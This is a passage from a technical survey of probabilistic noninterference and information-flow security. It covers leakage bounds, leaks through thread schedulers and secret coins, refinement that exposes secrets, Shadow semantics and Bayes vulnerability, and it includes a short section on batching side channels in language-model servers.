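The distance is ½ × (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.001. The ratio for output s is 0.001 divided by 0, so no r satisfies the ratio bound. The system also fails the possibilistic test, because the sets of possible outputs, {s, ok} and {s′, ok}, differ. An additive tolerance of 0.001 still accepts it. An additive tolerance can therefore accept a system that possibilistic noninterference rejects, even though exact probabilistic noninterference is stronger than possibilistic noninterference. When outputs are countable, a ratio bound cannot accept such a system, because an output with probability zero under one secret must have probability zero under every secret.

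The effect of such a leak depends on how hard the secret was to guess. With two equally likely secrets, seeing one output raises an observer's chance of guessing correctly from 0.5 to 0.5005. With a random 128-bit key, it raises the chance from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to about 1 in 1000, although the distance is 0.001 in both cases. If the system runs 1000 times with the same key, it prints the key at least once with probability 0.63.

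Beauquier and colleagues also measure leaks by a difference in probabilities, but they compare beliefs about the secret instead of the probabilities of outputs. They choose a property of the system's runs and find the largest difference between its probabilities after any two public observations. Suppose s and s′ are equally likely beforehand, and the property is that the secret is s. Its probability is 1 after output s and 0 after output s′, so the difference is 1, the largest possible, even though the same system's total variation distance is 0.001. Anyone who claims that a system leaks "at most 0.001" therefore has to specify which probabilities they are comparing.

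A program that Aldini and colleagues describe has the same distance but a less damaging leak. It sets a public variable to a bank customer's four-digit PIN with a small probability, and otherwise to a random number from 0 to 9999. If that probability is 0.001, the true PIN appears with probability 0.001 + 0.999/10,000 = 0.0010999, and each other number appears with probability 0.0000999. An observer who sees a number cannot tell whether it is the PIN, and if all PINs were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is the PIN is only 0.0010999.

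| System | Total variation distance | Largest probability ratio | Same possible outputs for every secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy word, n = 1000, e = 0.01 | 0.99 | 99,001 | yes |
| PIN program, probability 0.001 | 0.001 | about 11 | yes |
| Secret printed once in 1000 runs | 0.001 | unbounded | no |

Requiring both a small distance and equal sets of possible outputs would accept the PIN program and reject the system that prints its secret once in 1000 runs, but adding a tiny amount of noise to that system makes it meet both requirements. Suppose there are 1000 equally likely secrets, and that once in a billion runs the system also prints one of them at random, whatever the true secret is. Every secret can then produce every output, and the distance is still 0.001. Yet an observer who sees a secret printed can be 99.9999% sure that it is the true one. A ratio bound detects this leak, since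 the largest ratio is now about a billion.

Ratio bounds have the opposite weakness, because they ignore how rarely a bad output occurs. If the system printed its secret once in 2¹²⁸ runs, nobody would ever see it happen, but the ratio would still be unbounded. A common compromise uses both tolerances:

P(S | p, s) ≤ r × P(S | p, s′) + d.

The combined bound reduces to the ratio bound when d = 0 and to the additive bound when r = 1. The system that prints its secret once in 1000 runs satisfies the combined bound with r = 1 and d = 0.001, so the bound protects a valuable secret only if d is far smaller than 0.001.

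### Is exact equality too strict?

Gray and Syverson consider the objection that a system satisfying their definition would be useless, because users who already know the probability of every output would learn nothing from using it. They reply that "the public side" means all public users and programs together. In a database with public and secret records, the public side includes the people who entered the public records. One user who queries the database may learn a lot from the answer, but the answer depends only on what public users put in. The definition allows outputs to depend on public inputs in any way, as long as they don't depend on the secret.

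This answers the objection for systems whose public outputs don't have to depend on the secret. In other systems they do. Aldini and colleagues give the example of a cash machine, which must respond differently to a correct PIN and a wrong one, so anyone who tries a PIN learns something and may guess correctly by luck. They conclude that absolute secrecy is impossible here and that the designer should instead make the probability of a successful guess small enough. With 10,000 equally likely PINs and three attempts, that probability is 3 in 10,000.

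But the cash machine also fails under the additive tolerance defined above. Suppose the thief enters 1234. If the true PIN is 1234, the machine pays out with probability 1, and if it is 5678, the machine refuses with probability 1, so the distance between the two output distributions is 1. The figure of 3 in 10,000 is an average over all the PINs the customer might have, so it requires a prior, whereas comparing two fixed secrets does not. Halpern and O'Neill suggest expressing secrecy as a list of facts that the observer must not learn, so that a designer can release information by removing facts from the list. The cash machine could then reveal whether an entered PIN is correct while keeping everything else about the PIN secret.

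A system that encrypts a secret 1000-bit message with a random 128-bit key and publishes the result fails even the possibilistic test. Each encrypted text can come from at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, one for each key, so most messages could not have produced the text that the observer sees. This matters only to an observer who can try all the keys, which no real computer can do.

Backes and Pfitzmann (2002) note that a system built on real cryptography usually keeps its secrets only as long as nobody breaks the cryptography, and that a break is possible but has only negligible probability. Their definition in *Computational Probabilistic Non-interference* therefore includes a computational version. A probability is negligible if it falls faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of the key length as the key gets longer. Halpern and O'Neill similarly propose replacing what an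 observer could know in principle with what an observer with limited computing power can work out.

Gray and Syverson concede that their definition describes an ideal and that real systems are too complex to be perfectly secure and still do their job properly. They defend the ideal because it shows what is possible, and they expect practical verification to use definitions that allow a limited flow of information. Gray had planned from the start to define perfect noninterference first and then relax it to allow a measured amount of leakage, such as 2 bits per minute. He thought nobody could properly define a tolerance for insecurity without first understanding what perfect security means.

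A limit on bits per minute has a weakness because it restricts only the average flow. The capacity of a channel is the largest average number of bits per use that a sender can transmit reliably. Gray's machine, whose output matches the secret bit 95% of the time, has a capacity of about 0.71 bits per output, so three outputs a minute would exceed the limit of 2 bits per minute. The system that prints its 128-bit key once in 1000 runs has a capacity of 0.001 × 128 = 0.128 bits per run. At one run per minute, it stays far below the limit but prints the whole key every 17 hours on average.

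## Leaks through the scheduler

A program can give its outputs different probabilities without making any random choice of its own. If it has several threads, the scheduler decides which of them runs next, and many schedulers decide at random. A secret that affects how long one thread takes then also affects which thread is likely to finish first. Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow, in *Noninterfering Schedulers*, give an example in which h is a secret whole number, zero or more, and l is a public variable:

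```
counting thread:   while h > 0 do h := h - 1;   l := 2
writing thread:    l := 1
```

Both threads write to l, so its final value shows which of them wrote last. Either thread can be last whatever h is, so the same two final values are possible for every h. The program therefore passes the possibilistic test for an observer who sees only the final value.

### What the countdown reveals

Suppose that each test, subtraction and assignment takes one step, and that before every step the scheduler chooses between the unfinished threads with a fair coin. The counting thread makes h + 1 tests, because the last one finds that h is 0. It also makes h subtractions and one assignment, which gives 2h + 2 steps in all. The final value of l is 1 only if the counting thread finishes before the writing thread has run, and for that the coin must choose it 2h + 2 times in a row. So

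P(final l = 2) = 1 − 2^−(2h+2).

| Secret h | Steps of the counting thread | Probability that l ends as 1 | Probability that l ends as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 15/16 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/64 | 63/64 |
| 10 | 22 | about 1 in 4.2 million | almost 1 |

An observer learns little from one run. The total variation distance between the distributions for h = 0 and h = 1 is 3/16, so if these two secrets are equally likely, a guess from one final value is right with probability at most 0.59. But the observer may be able to run the program 100 times with the same h. On average, 25 of these runs end with l = 1 if h = 0, and about 6 do if h = 1. An observer who guesses h = 0 when at least 14 runs end with l = 1, and h = 1 otherwise, is wrong less than 0.5% of the time under either secret. Distinguishing large secrets takes far more runs. To tell 10 from 11, for example, the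 observer must distinguish a chance of 1 in 4.2 million from a chance of 1 in 16.8 million.

These figures depend on the scheduler. A round-robin scheduler gives the threads turns of a fixed number of steps. Suppose a turn lasts two steps and the counting thread goes first. If h is 0, the counting thread finishes within its first turn, and the writing thread then sets l to 1. If h is larger, the counting thread is still counting when its turn ends, so it writes last and l ends as 2. An observer can therefore tell with certainty from a single run whether h is 0. With turns of one step, l ends as 2 for every h, so its final value reveals nothing about h.

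### Putting the secret work into one step

One remedy is to prevent the scheduler from interrupting any computation whose length depends on a secret. In earlier work, Volpano and Smith had designed typing rules that guarantee possibilistic noninterference for programs with several threads. Volpano and Smith, in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, show that those rules are too weak once the scheduler is random. In their example x is a secret bit, y is public, and c is a command that takes many steps and does not assign to y:

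```
thread A:   if x = 1 then (c; c);   y := 1
thread B:   c;   y := 0
```

When x is 1, thread A has about twice as much work as thread B, so it will probably write last and leave y at 1. When x is 0, thread A has almost no work, so it will probably write first and y will end as 0. Even if c is a single step that does nothing, y ends as 1 with probability 13/16 when x is 1 and 1/2 when x is 0. With ten such steps, the final y equals x with probability 0.975 when x is 1 and 0.997 when x is 0.

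The typing rules keep the 1996 type system's ban on storing secret expressions in public variables. They also forbid secret variables in the condition of a while loop. A branch on a secret may not contain while loops or assignments to public variables. The language has a for loop, which computes its number of repetitions once, at the start, and so always finishes. That number may depend on a secret if the loop's body follows the same restrictions as a branch on a secret.

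Volpano and Smith add a command called protect to these rules, which makes everything inside it run as one step of the scheduler. Every branch or for loop that depends on a secret must be inside a protect. Other threads then cannot run during the secret computation, so its length has no effect on the order in which threads write public data.

The countdown program breaks these rules because its while loop tests h. A programmer can rewrite the counting thread as

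```
protect (for h do h := h - 1);   l := 2
```

which takes two steps for every h. Under the fair coin, l now ends as 2 with probability 3/4 whatever the secret is.

Volpano and Smith prove that for any program that follows the rules, the final public values have the same joint distribution for every initial secret. They compare two runs that start with the same public data and different secrets, and show that after every step, each state one run can have reached has the same probability as the matching state of the other. They assume a uniform scheduler, which picks each unfinished thread with equal probability, and note that any other fixed distribution would work.

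The method makes all other threads wait while a protected section runs, and how long it runs can depend on the secret. An outside observer with a clock can still measure the wait. The proof also assumes that threads do not create new threads.

### Conditions for every scheduler

Sabelfeld and Sands instead looked for a condition on programs that works under every scheduler. As Popescu and colleagues describe it, this condition, strong security, requires each thread to match its counterpart step for step in any two runs that differ only in their secrets, so the number of steps a thread takes cannot depend on a secret. This rules out the countdown program, but also a thread that counts h down to zero and never touches a public variable. A programmer can often satisfy the condition by padding, for example by always making 1000 passes through the loop and changing h only while it is above zero,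 but then every run takes as long as the slowest.

Sabelfeld later proved that no weaker condition covers the whole class of schedulers and also lets an analyst check threads separately and then combine them.

Smith kept the uniform scheduler but dropped the lockstep requirement. His definition, a weak probabilistic bisimulation, sorts the states of a running program into classes. All states in a class must look alike to the observer, and from each of them the program must have the same probability of entering any given other class next. The number of steps the program spends in a class doesn't matter. A program is secure if, for any two secrets, its runs pass through corresponding classes with the same probabilities. The countdown program fails because the probability that l changes from 1 to 2 depends on h.

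Zdancewic and Myers remove the scheduler's influence on public data. Their condition, observational determinism, requires the observer to see the same sequence of public values in every run that starts from the same public data. They enforce it with a type system and an analysis that rules out data races, in which threads use the same variable in no fixed order and at least one writes to it. If no scheduling choice can change what the observer sees, the probabilities of those choices don't matter. But the condition also rejects harmless programs, such as one in which one thread sets l to 1, another sets it to 2, and neither uses a secret.

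| Approach | Schedulers covered | May a thread's number of steps depend on a secret? | May threads race to write public data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected sections | uniform, or another fixed distribution | only inside one protected step | yes |
| Strong security | all | no | yes |
| Weak probabilistic bisimulation | uniform | yes, if no public write waits for it | yes |
| Observational determinism | all | yes, if no public write waits for it | no |

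Other researchers changed the scheduler instead. Russo and Sabelfeld let threads declare how secret they are, so the scheduler can treat secret threads differently. Boudol and Castellani wrote the scheduler itself as a program that runs beside the threads it controls, though their method does not cover random schedulers.

### Schedulers that are themselves noninterfering

Popescu and colleagues wanted a single result that covers many schedulers and still allows programs to have races on public data and running times that depend on secrets. They prove that one condition on the scheduler and another on the program together guarantee probabilistic noninterference.

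In this model, a scheduler is a rule that gives each available thread a probability of running next. The rule may use the history of the run, which records the threads that have run and those that were available at each point. It cannot use the values of variables. A thread is visible at a given moment if it, or a thread it creates, will later change public data. Otherwise it is invisible.

A scheduler is noninterfering if, for every history and every visible thread v, two probabilities are equal. The first is the probability that v will be the next visible thread to run, after any number of invisible steps. The second is the probability that the scheduler would pick v immediately if the invisible threads were removed from both the history and the set of waiting threads. This definition adapts Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test, with threads in place of users and their steps in place of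 commands.

The uniform scheduler passes. Suppose two visible and three invisible threads are waiting, and let p be the probability that v, one of the visible threads, is the next visible thread to run. The scheduler picks v at once with probability 1/5. With probability 3/5 it picks an invisible thread, after which, if all five threads are still waiting, the situation is the same as before. So p = 1/5 + (3/5)p, which gives p = 1/2, the same as if only the two visible threads existed. The answer doesn't change if invisible threads finish or create others, because the scheduler always treats the two visible threads alike. The model assumes a limit on how many threads one step can create. Without it, invisible threads could multiply so quickly that the visible ones might never run again.

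The round-robin scheduler passes because it keeps the threads in a queue ordered by how long they have waited, and removing the invisible threads leaves the visible ones in the same order.

Round-robin scheduling can leak information if the first turn lasts one step and each later turn lasts one step longer than the one before. Suppose visible thread a had the first turn, invisible thread m had the second, and visible thread b has now run for two steps of the third. Since b has one step left, it runs next. If m had never existed, b would have had the second turn and already finished it, so a would run next. The order in which a and b run therefore reveals whether m had a turn, which may depend on a secret.

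The condition on the program compares two runs that start with the same public data and different secrets. Popescu and colleagues adapt this form of bisimulation from work by Mantel and Sudbrock. While a thread can still affect public data, its steps in the two runs must match one for one, have the same effect on public data, and create matching threads. Once a thread becomes invisible in one run, its counterpart must also be invisible or have finished. From then on, each may take any number of steps.

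The proof removes the invisible threads from both runs. Because the scheduler is noninterfering, removing them does not change the probabilities of the visible threads' steps. Because the program satisfies its condition, the remaining visible steps form the same tree of possibilities for both secrets, so the same scheduler gives them the same probabilities. An analyst therefore needs to check the scheduler only once, and can then show that a program is probabilistically secure without calculating its probabilities.

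The guarantee is the same as in Smith's definition, but it holds for every noninterfering scheduler. It covers the whole sequence of public states, including the final one, and applies to programs that never finish, but it does not cover running time. The model also measures a thread's turn in steps, whereas operating systems usually measure it in time, so a secret that slows down a step of a visible thread can still affect when that thread's turn ends.

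The theorem does not contradict the earlier example in which a round-robin scheduler revealed whether h was 0, because the countdown program fails the condition on programs. After its first test, the counting thread sets l to 2 if h is 0 but subtracts 1 from h if h is 1. The thread is visible in both runs because it will eventually write to l, and the two steps affect public data differently, so they do not match.

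Splitting the counting thread in two makes the program pass:

```
thread 1:   while h > 0 do h := h - 1
thread 2:   l := 2
thread 3:   l := 1
```

Thread 1 is invisible from the start, so its running time may depend on h. The other two threads do not use h. Under the uniform scheduler, thread 2 writes last with probability 1/2 for every h. But this is a different program, since the assignment of 2 no longer waits for the countdown. If a programmer needs it to wait, the theorem does not help.

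Popescu and colleagues give a more useful example, a server that runs forever. In each round it reads two public inputs and starts three threads. One updates a private database with the first input, and how long this takes depends on what the database contains. The other two add the inputs to a public database, in either order. The theorem shows this server is secure under uniform and round-robin scheduling. Strong security rejects it because of the private update's running time, and observational determinism rejects it because of the race between the two public updates.

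### Schedulers that can see secret coins

All these results assume that a scheduler cannot use the program's private data. Researchers who analyse security protocols often start from a more powerful scheduler. To cover every possible order of events, they allow any rule that picks the next step from the complete history of the run, including the results of coin tosses that were meant to stay secret.

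*Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2007) gives an example in which a receiver tosses a fair coin to decide which of two senders may deliver a message over a private channel. The receiver then emits the same public signal, "ok", in both cases, so an outsider should not be able to tell who the sender was. But suppose that two outside programs are waiting for the signal, one that prints "s" when it receives it and one that prints "t". Only one can receive the signal, and the scheduler decides which. A scheduler that can use the coin's result could give the signal to the first program if sender 1 succeeded and to the second if sender 2 did. The printed letter would then identify the sender with certainty.

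The same problem affects the dining cryptographers protocol, which David Chaum published in 1988. Three cryptographers have finished dinner, and either one of them or an outside party, the master, is paying. They want to find out whether one of them is paying without learning who it is. They sit in a circle, and each tosses a fair coin that one neighbour can also see, so each of them sees two coins. Each cryptographer then announces a bit, namely

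(1 if paying, otherwise 0) xor one coin xor the other coin.

Every coin enters two announcements, so all the coins cancel when the three announcements are combined with xor. The result is 1 if a cryptographer is paying and 0 if the master is. When a cryptographer is paying, the announcements contain an odd number of 1s, and each of the four such combinations has probability 1/4 whichever cryptographer is paying. The values of the announcements therefore satisfy probabilistic noninterference with respect to the payer's identity. But if the scheduler can use the master's secret choice, it can always let the payer speak first, and the order of the announcements then reveals the payer.

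Earlier analyses avoided the problem by ignoring the order of announcements. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi point out that this would not help with the two senders, because that leak does not come from the order of public events. They restrict the scheduler instead. Every action in their language has a label, and the scheduler picks the next action by naming a label. If the two outcomes of a secret coin toss lead to actions with the same labels, the scheduler cannot treat them differently. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi label the dining cryptographers protocol this way and prove that, for every such scheduler, each sequence of announcements has the same probability whichever cryptographer is paying. If the payer is an open choice instead of a random one, they assign that choice to a second scheduler that does not cooperate with the first.

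Andrés (2011), in *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*, lets the scheduler's choices depend only on what it can observe. He describes the scheduler as someone at a screen with one button for each component that can move next. After each press, the screen shows any public output and a new set of buttons. If two runs have produced the same screens, outputs and presses so far, the scheduler must press the same button in both. Andrés calls such schedulers admissible and requires equal output probabilities only under them.

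Under this restriction, a secret can still reach the scheduler through the buttons. Suppose a component secretly chooses between two messages, one that wakes component Q and one that wakes component T, and each prints the same output when woken. An observer who sees only outputs learns nothing, but one who also sees which component is running learns the choice. Andrés therefore defines security separately for these two observers, and for a third who cooperates with the scheduler and also sees which components are ready to run. He proves that, in systems that make one secret choice, the third observer can break the protection only where the second already can.

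Andrés notes that several problems about restricted schedulers are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them in every case, and he expects that checking his own security condition is undecidable too.

### Schedules written in advance

A stricter way to hide secret coins from the scheduler is to make it commit to all its choices before the program starts. Algorithm designers call such a scheduler an oblivious adversary, because it must choose without seeing any random results. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) gives proof rules for programs that run against such an adversary. It represents the schedule as an endless tape of numbers, which settles open choices in the same way as O'Neill and colleagues' fixed list.

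Their first example is a cache that holds one of two pages. In each round the adversary requests a page. If the cache doesn't hold it, the program records a miss and refills the cache with a page chosen by a fair coin. An adversary that can see the coin requests the missing page each round and causes n misses in n rounds. An adversary that must write its requests on the tape in advance does this with probability only 1/2ⁿ.

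But even a tape written in advance can leak a coin toss. In a program that Chen and colleagues use to show this, x is a fair coin and the adversary chooses y and z:

```
x := 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2
if x = 0 then y := next number on the tape
z := next number on the tape
```

Suppose the tape begins 1, 0. If x is 1, the program skips the second line and z receives the first number, which is 1. If x is 0, y receives the first number and z receives the second, which is 0. So z always equals x, even though the adversary wrote the tape before the toss. The leak arises because the two branches read different amounts of tape.

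Chen and colleagues' proof rules mark each random result as private or leaked. A result is private if it is independent of the program's position on the tape. A proof may treat the adversary's later choices as independent of a result only if that result is private. They compare a leak through the tape position with an implicit flow, in which the program's choice of branch reveals a secret. They designed the logic to prove randomized programs correct, and it does not itself establish noninterference.

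The countdown program leaks in the same way when its threads run in an order written on a tape. Suppose the tape begins "counting, counting, writing". With h = 0, the counting thread finishes before the writing thread runs, and l ends as 1. With h = 1, the counting thread has made only one test and one subtraction when the writing thread runs, so the counting thread writes last and l ends as 2. A program can therefore leak a secret even when the scheduler's choices don't depend on it, if the secret determines how many of those choices the program uses.

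### Requests that share a batch

A server that runs a language model for many users also has a scheduler. Its processors are most efficient when they handle many requests at once, so the scheduler groups waiting requests into a batch, and the server computes the next token for all of them. Which requests share a batch depends on who else is using the server at the time. In the terms used here, one user's prompt is the public input p, the model's answer to it is the public output, and the other users' requests are the secret.

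In exact arithmetic, a standard language model computes each request's scores from that request's own text, so the other requests in its batch should make no difference. But computers round, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A processor may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

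Such tiny differences can change an answer even under greedy choice, which uses no randomness. Suppose that token A's score is the sum 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3, token B's score is 0.6, and B wins ties. Adding from left to right gives slightly more than 0.6, so A wins, but adding from right to left gives a tie, so the server picks B. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may differ completely.

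This can break noninterference in its possibilistic form. If some answer to a prompt appears only when the batch contains other requests, a user who receives it knows that someone else was using the server. If the same answers are possible under any amount of traffic, a user can instead send the prompt many times and count how often each answer appears, as an observer of the countdown program counts final values. When only batch size affects the rounding, the user can learn how busy the server is but nothing about what other people wrote.

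Other people's text can affect the answer if an operation mixes data from different requests. Servers often save memory by rounding numbers to a coarse scale, for example to multiples of 1/127 of the largest value present. If the server computes one scale for the whole batch, another user's data can change it. Suppose the first user's request contains the value 0.34. With a largest value of 1.27 in the batch, the multiples are 0.01 apart and 0.34 stays 0.34. If another request contains the value 12.7, the multiples are 0.1 apart and the first user's 0.34 becomes 0.3.

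Without running the model, an analyst can rule out this kind of mixing by tracing, operation by operation, which requests' data can reach which results. The analyst accepts the model only if each request's results depend on that request alone. This protects the contents of other requests for any fixed batch size. To hide the batch size as well, the server must use arithmetic that gives the same rounded result for every batch size. Neither measure hides the response time, which also depends on the traffic.

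## Leaks that appear when open or random choices are fixed

A specification that leaves a choice open is unfinished, and whoever implements it has to settle the choice. Take a program with a secret bit s and a public variable l:

```
l := 0 or l := 1
```

l can end as 0 or 1 whatever s is, so the program satisfies possibilistic noninterference. Now suppose an implementer replaces the line with `l := s`. The replacement is correct by the usual rules because l still ends as 0 or 1, as the specification allows, but l now holds the secret.

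Refinement replaces a specification with an implementation that allows only some of its behaviours. This can expose secrets, a problem that *How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (Morgan, 2009) calls the refinement paradox and traces to a 1988 paper by Jacob. In Morgan's short version, the usual rules let a programmer replace a secret that can have two values with one that can have only one, so it is no longer a secret.

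An implementer can introduce a leak by accident. C does not specify the contents of the unused bytes between a record's fields. Compilers often leave whatever was in memory before, so a program that sends the whole record over a network can send pieces of an old password.

### Why correctness survives and secrecy does not

Most requirements on programs concern one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. A system obeys the rule if each of its runs does, so an implementation that keeps only some of those runs also obeys it.

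Possibilistic noninterference also requires certain runs to exist. If l can end as 1 when s is 0, some run must also end with l as 1 when s is 1, and a refinement may remove that run.

| Program | Runs it allows, as pairs (s, l) | Hides s? |
|---|---|---|
| `l := 0 or l := 1` | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | yes |
| `l := s` | (0,0), (1,1) | no |
| `l := 0` | (0,0), (1,0) | yes |

Both implementations keep two of the four runs, and whether the secret is safe depends only on which two they keep. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. They prove that ordinary refinement preserves a hyperproperty exactly when every subset of an acceptable set of runs is also acceptable. Generalized noninterference doesn't meet this condition, because it requires a system that contains any two runs to contain a third.

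The same difficulty arises for properties other than secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider consider a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. A system with nine runs of 0.5 seconds and one of 3 seconds has a mean of 0.75 seconds and meets the limit, but an implementation that keeps only the slow run does not.

McIver, Meinicke and Morgan (2010), in *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference*, note that an open choice can mean either that the specifier does not care which option the program takes or that the program will choose unpredictably when it runs. Refinement relies on the first meaning, since an implementer may pick any option if the specifier does not care. The argument that l hides s relies on unpredictability, which the specification does not guarantee. On this view the original program was never secure. *A probabilistic approach to information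 hiding* quotes Roscoe, who wrote that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to defend the security of a process that is allowed to behave insecurely.

### Requiring a deterministic public view

Roscoe's remedy is to require that the public user's view be deterministic. Roscoe and Huang (2013), in *Checking noninterference in Timed CSP*, describe this as a well-established definition of noninterference for CSP, a notation for communicating processes. The analyst abstracts away the secret events and checks that what remains is deterministic. This check rejects the program `l := 0 or l := 1`, which an implementer could otherwise turn into `l := s`.

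A deterministic view remains deterministic under refinement because a violation requires two runs that start alike for the public user and later differ, and removing runs cannot create such a pair. Observational determinism, which Zdancewic and Myers require of programs with threads, has the same advantage, and *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security* presents it as a way to eliminate refinement attacks.

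However, many harmless programs fail this definition. A program that ignores its secrets and prints a coin toss fails, and so does the one-time-pad program with a hidden fair coin, whose public output is supposed to vary from run to run. Roscoe and Huang add that the definition is unworkable in Timed CSP, a version of CSP that includes time, because many processes there have no deterministic refinement.

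### Settling every choice in advance

O'Neill and colleagues keep the open choices but check every way of settling them, using the fixed lists of zeros and ones described earlier. A single list per run is not enough. In this program, the open choice in the second line has no effect except to use up an entry:

```
read x from the secret user
if x = 0 then (do nothing or do nothing)
print 0 or print 1
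```

Suppose x is 0 or 1 and the list begins 1, 0. If x is 1, the program skips the second line, reads 1 and prints it. If x is 0, the second line uses up the 1, so the program then reads 0 and prints it. In both cases the output equals x. The same kind of leak arose above when the number of entries read from a scheduler's tape depended on a secret.

O'Neill and colleagues therefore mark every open choice as secret or public and give each kind its own list. In the example, the choice in the second line reads from the secret list, so the print always gets the first entry of the public list. They then apply their condition on strategies, with the set T of possible public traces now also depending on the pair of lists, r. A program satisfies noninterference under refinement if

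T(m, r, u, v) = T(m, r, u, v′) for every m, r and u and every two secret strategies v and v′.

The program `print 0 or print 1`, with its choice marked public, meets this condition. It may print 0 on one run and 1 on another, which a deterministic view would not allow.

But the condition does not rule out the implementation that copies the secret. No list written in advance makes the program print x for every x, so that implementation is not among the refinements the definition covers. Someone must check separately that the implementation makes its choices without looking at the secret.

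The definition also assumes that secret users have no control over the lists. A program that publicly prints 0 or 1 according to a choice marked secret satisfies the definition, although it reveals the first entry of the secret list. The type system that O'Neill and colleagues propose rejects this program.

### Refinements that reveal no more than the specification

One can instead keep the specification and restrict what counts as a refinement. Graham-Cumming and Sanders (1991) proposed an early trace-based method of this kind in *On the refinement of non-interference*. Morgan's Shadow semantics takes the same approach for programs that run from start to finish.

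Morgan divides variables into visible and hidden ones and assumes the attacker can step through the program as if in a debugger, seeing the current position in the code and every visible variable at each step. At the end of a run, the attacker can work out which values the hidden variable h might have, given everything seen during the run. Morgan calls this set of values the shadow of h.

If the program runs `h := 0 or h := 1` as two separate branches, the debugger shows which branch ran, so the shadow is {0} or {1}. If the program picks h from {0, 1} in one indivisible step, the attacker sees only that the step has finished, so the shadow is {0, 1}. The first program may be refined to `h := 0`, because the attacker would have known the value anyway, but the second may not. This restriction removes the paradox in Morgan's short version.

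The rule compares triples that contain the final visible value, the final hidden value and the shadow. For every triple (l, h, K) that the implementation can produce, the specification must be able to produce a triple (l, h, K′) in which K′ is a subset of K. The implementation may therefore leave the attacker with more candidates, but never with fewer. For the opening example, let h be the secret bit, which starts as 0 or 1 without the attacker knowing which:

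| Program | Final triples (l, h, shadow) | Secure refinement of the first program? |
|---|---|---|
| `l := 0 or l := 1` | (0, 0, {0,1}), (0, 1, {0,1}), (1, 0, {0,1}), (1, 1, {0,1}) | yes, trivially |
| `l := 0` | (0, 0, {0,1}), (0, 1, {0,1}) | yes |
| `l := h` | (0, 0, {0}), (1, 1, {1}) | no |

The last program fails because {0, 1} is not a subset of {0}.

Comparing whole triples matters because a program is usually part of a larger one. Suppose one program picks h from {0, 1} in one step and sets l to h, and another does the same but sets l to 1 − h. In both, l can be 0 or 1, h can be 0 or 1, and the shadow is {0} or {1}, so a rule that checked l, h and the shadow separately would treat the programs as equal. But if the next instruction is `l := l + h`, then l ends as 0 or 2 after the first program and always as 1 after the second. Morgan's rule distinguishes the two, and he argues that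 whenever it distinguishes programs, some surrounding program can expose the difference.

The debugger may look like an excessively strong attacker. Morgan derives its powers from the wish to keep the ordinary rules of refinement wherever secrets are not involved. Consider

```
l := h;   l := 0;   (l := 0 or l := 1)
```

The last line overwrites l, so the second assignment makes no difference and the program is equivalent to `l := h; (l := 0 or l := 1)`. Since l already holds 0 or 1, leaving it unchanged is one way to resolve the last choice, so the program may be refined to `l := h`, which reveals h. If refinement never adds a leak, the original program must already reveal h even though it overwrites l, so we must assume that the attacker can remember overwritten values. By a similar argument, we must also assume that the attacker sees which branch a program takes.

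The drawback is that Shadow semantics counts leaks that a weaker observer could not use. For example, it counts a leak when a program stores a secret in a visible variable and then erases it, or branches on a secret even though both branches do nothing. For such code to pass, programmers must put it in a single indivisible step. Kammüller's *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (2024) adopts Morgan's solution in a framework for the proof assistant Isabelle, which checks mathematical proofs.

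### Refinement with probabilities

A shadow is only the set of values that a hidden variable might have. Suppose a program picks a hidden bit x in one step and then sets l to h xor x. The shadow of h stays {0, 1}, and Morgan proves that the whole operation reveals nothing. But if the program picks x = 0 with probability 0.99, l almost always equals h, even though the shadow is still {0, 1}.

Hoang, McIver and colleagues (2014), in *Abstractions of non-interference security*, compare Shadow semantics with a version that replaces the set with a probability distribution. In their example, h is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the program sets l to the remainder of h divided by 2. With probability 1/3 the attacker sees 1 and knows that h is 1. With probability 2/3 the attacker sees 0 and is left with 0 and 2, each equally likely. The chance that the attacker's best guess is right, called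 the Bayes vulnerability, is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

Without seeing l, the attacker would be right with probability 1/3.

McIver and colleagues show that requiring an implementation's Bayes vulnerability to be no higher than the specification's is not enough when the program is part of a larger one. Their example of a leak has three boxes of two balls each. Box 0 has two black balls, box 1 has one of each colour and box 2 has two white ones. The program picks a box h at random and shows the attacker one ball from it. After a white ball, box 2 has probability 2/3, and after a black ball, box 0 does, so the Bayes vulnerability is 2/3 either way.

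The remainder program and the ball program therefore look equally secure. Now let a further instruction change h:

| Next instruction | Vulnerability after seeing the remainder | Vulnerability after seeing a ball |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| h becomes its remainder when divided by 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| h becomes 1 if it was 2, and otherwise 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

Neither program can safely replace the other. McIver and colleagues accept an implementation only if, inside every surrounding program, its Bayes vulnerability is no higher than the specification's. They prove that such an implementation is also no worse by three other common measures of uncertainty, including Shannon entropy, although those measures can disagree with Bayes vulnerability when programs are compared in isolation.

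Comparing programs also gives a designer a simple way to permit some leakage. If the specification reveals the last three binary digits of a secret number, an implementation that reveals two of them is acceptable, but one that reveals four is not. However, the model covers only random choices, not open ones. McIver and colleagues name covering both as a long-term aim.

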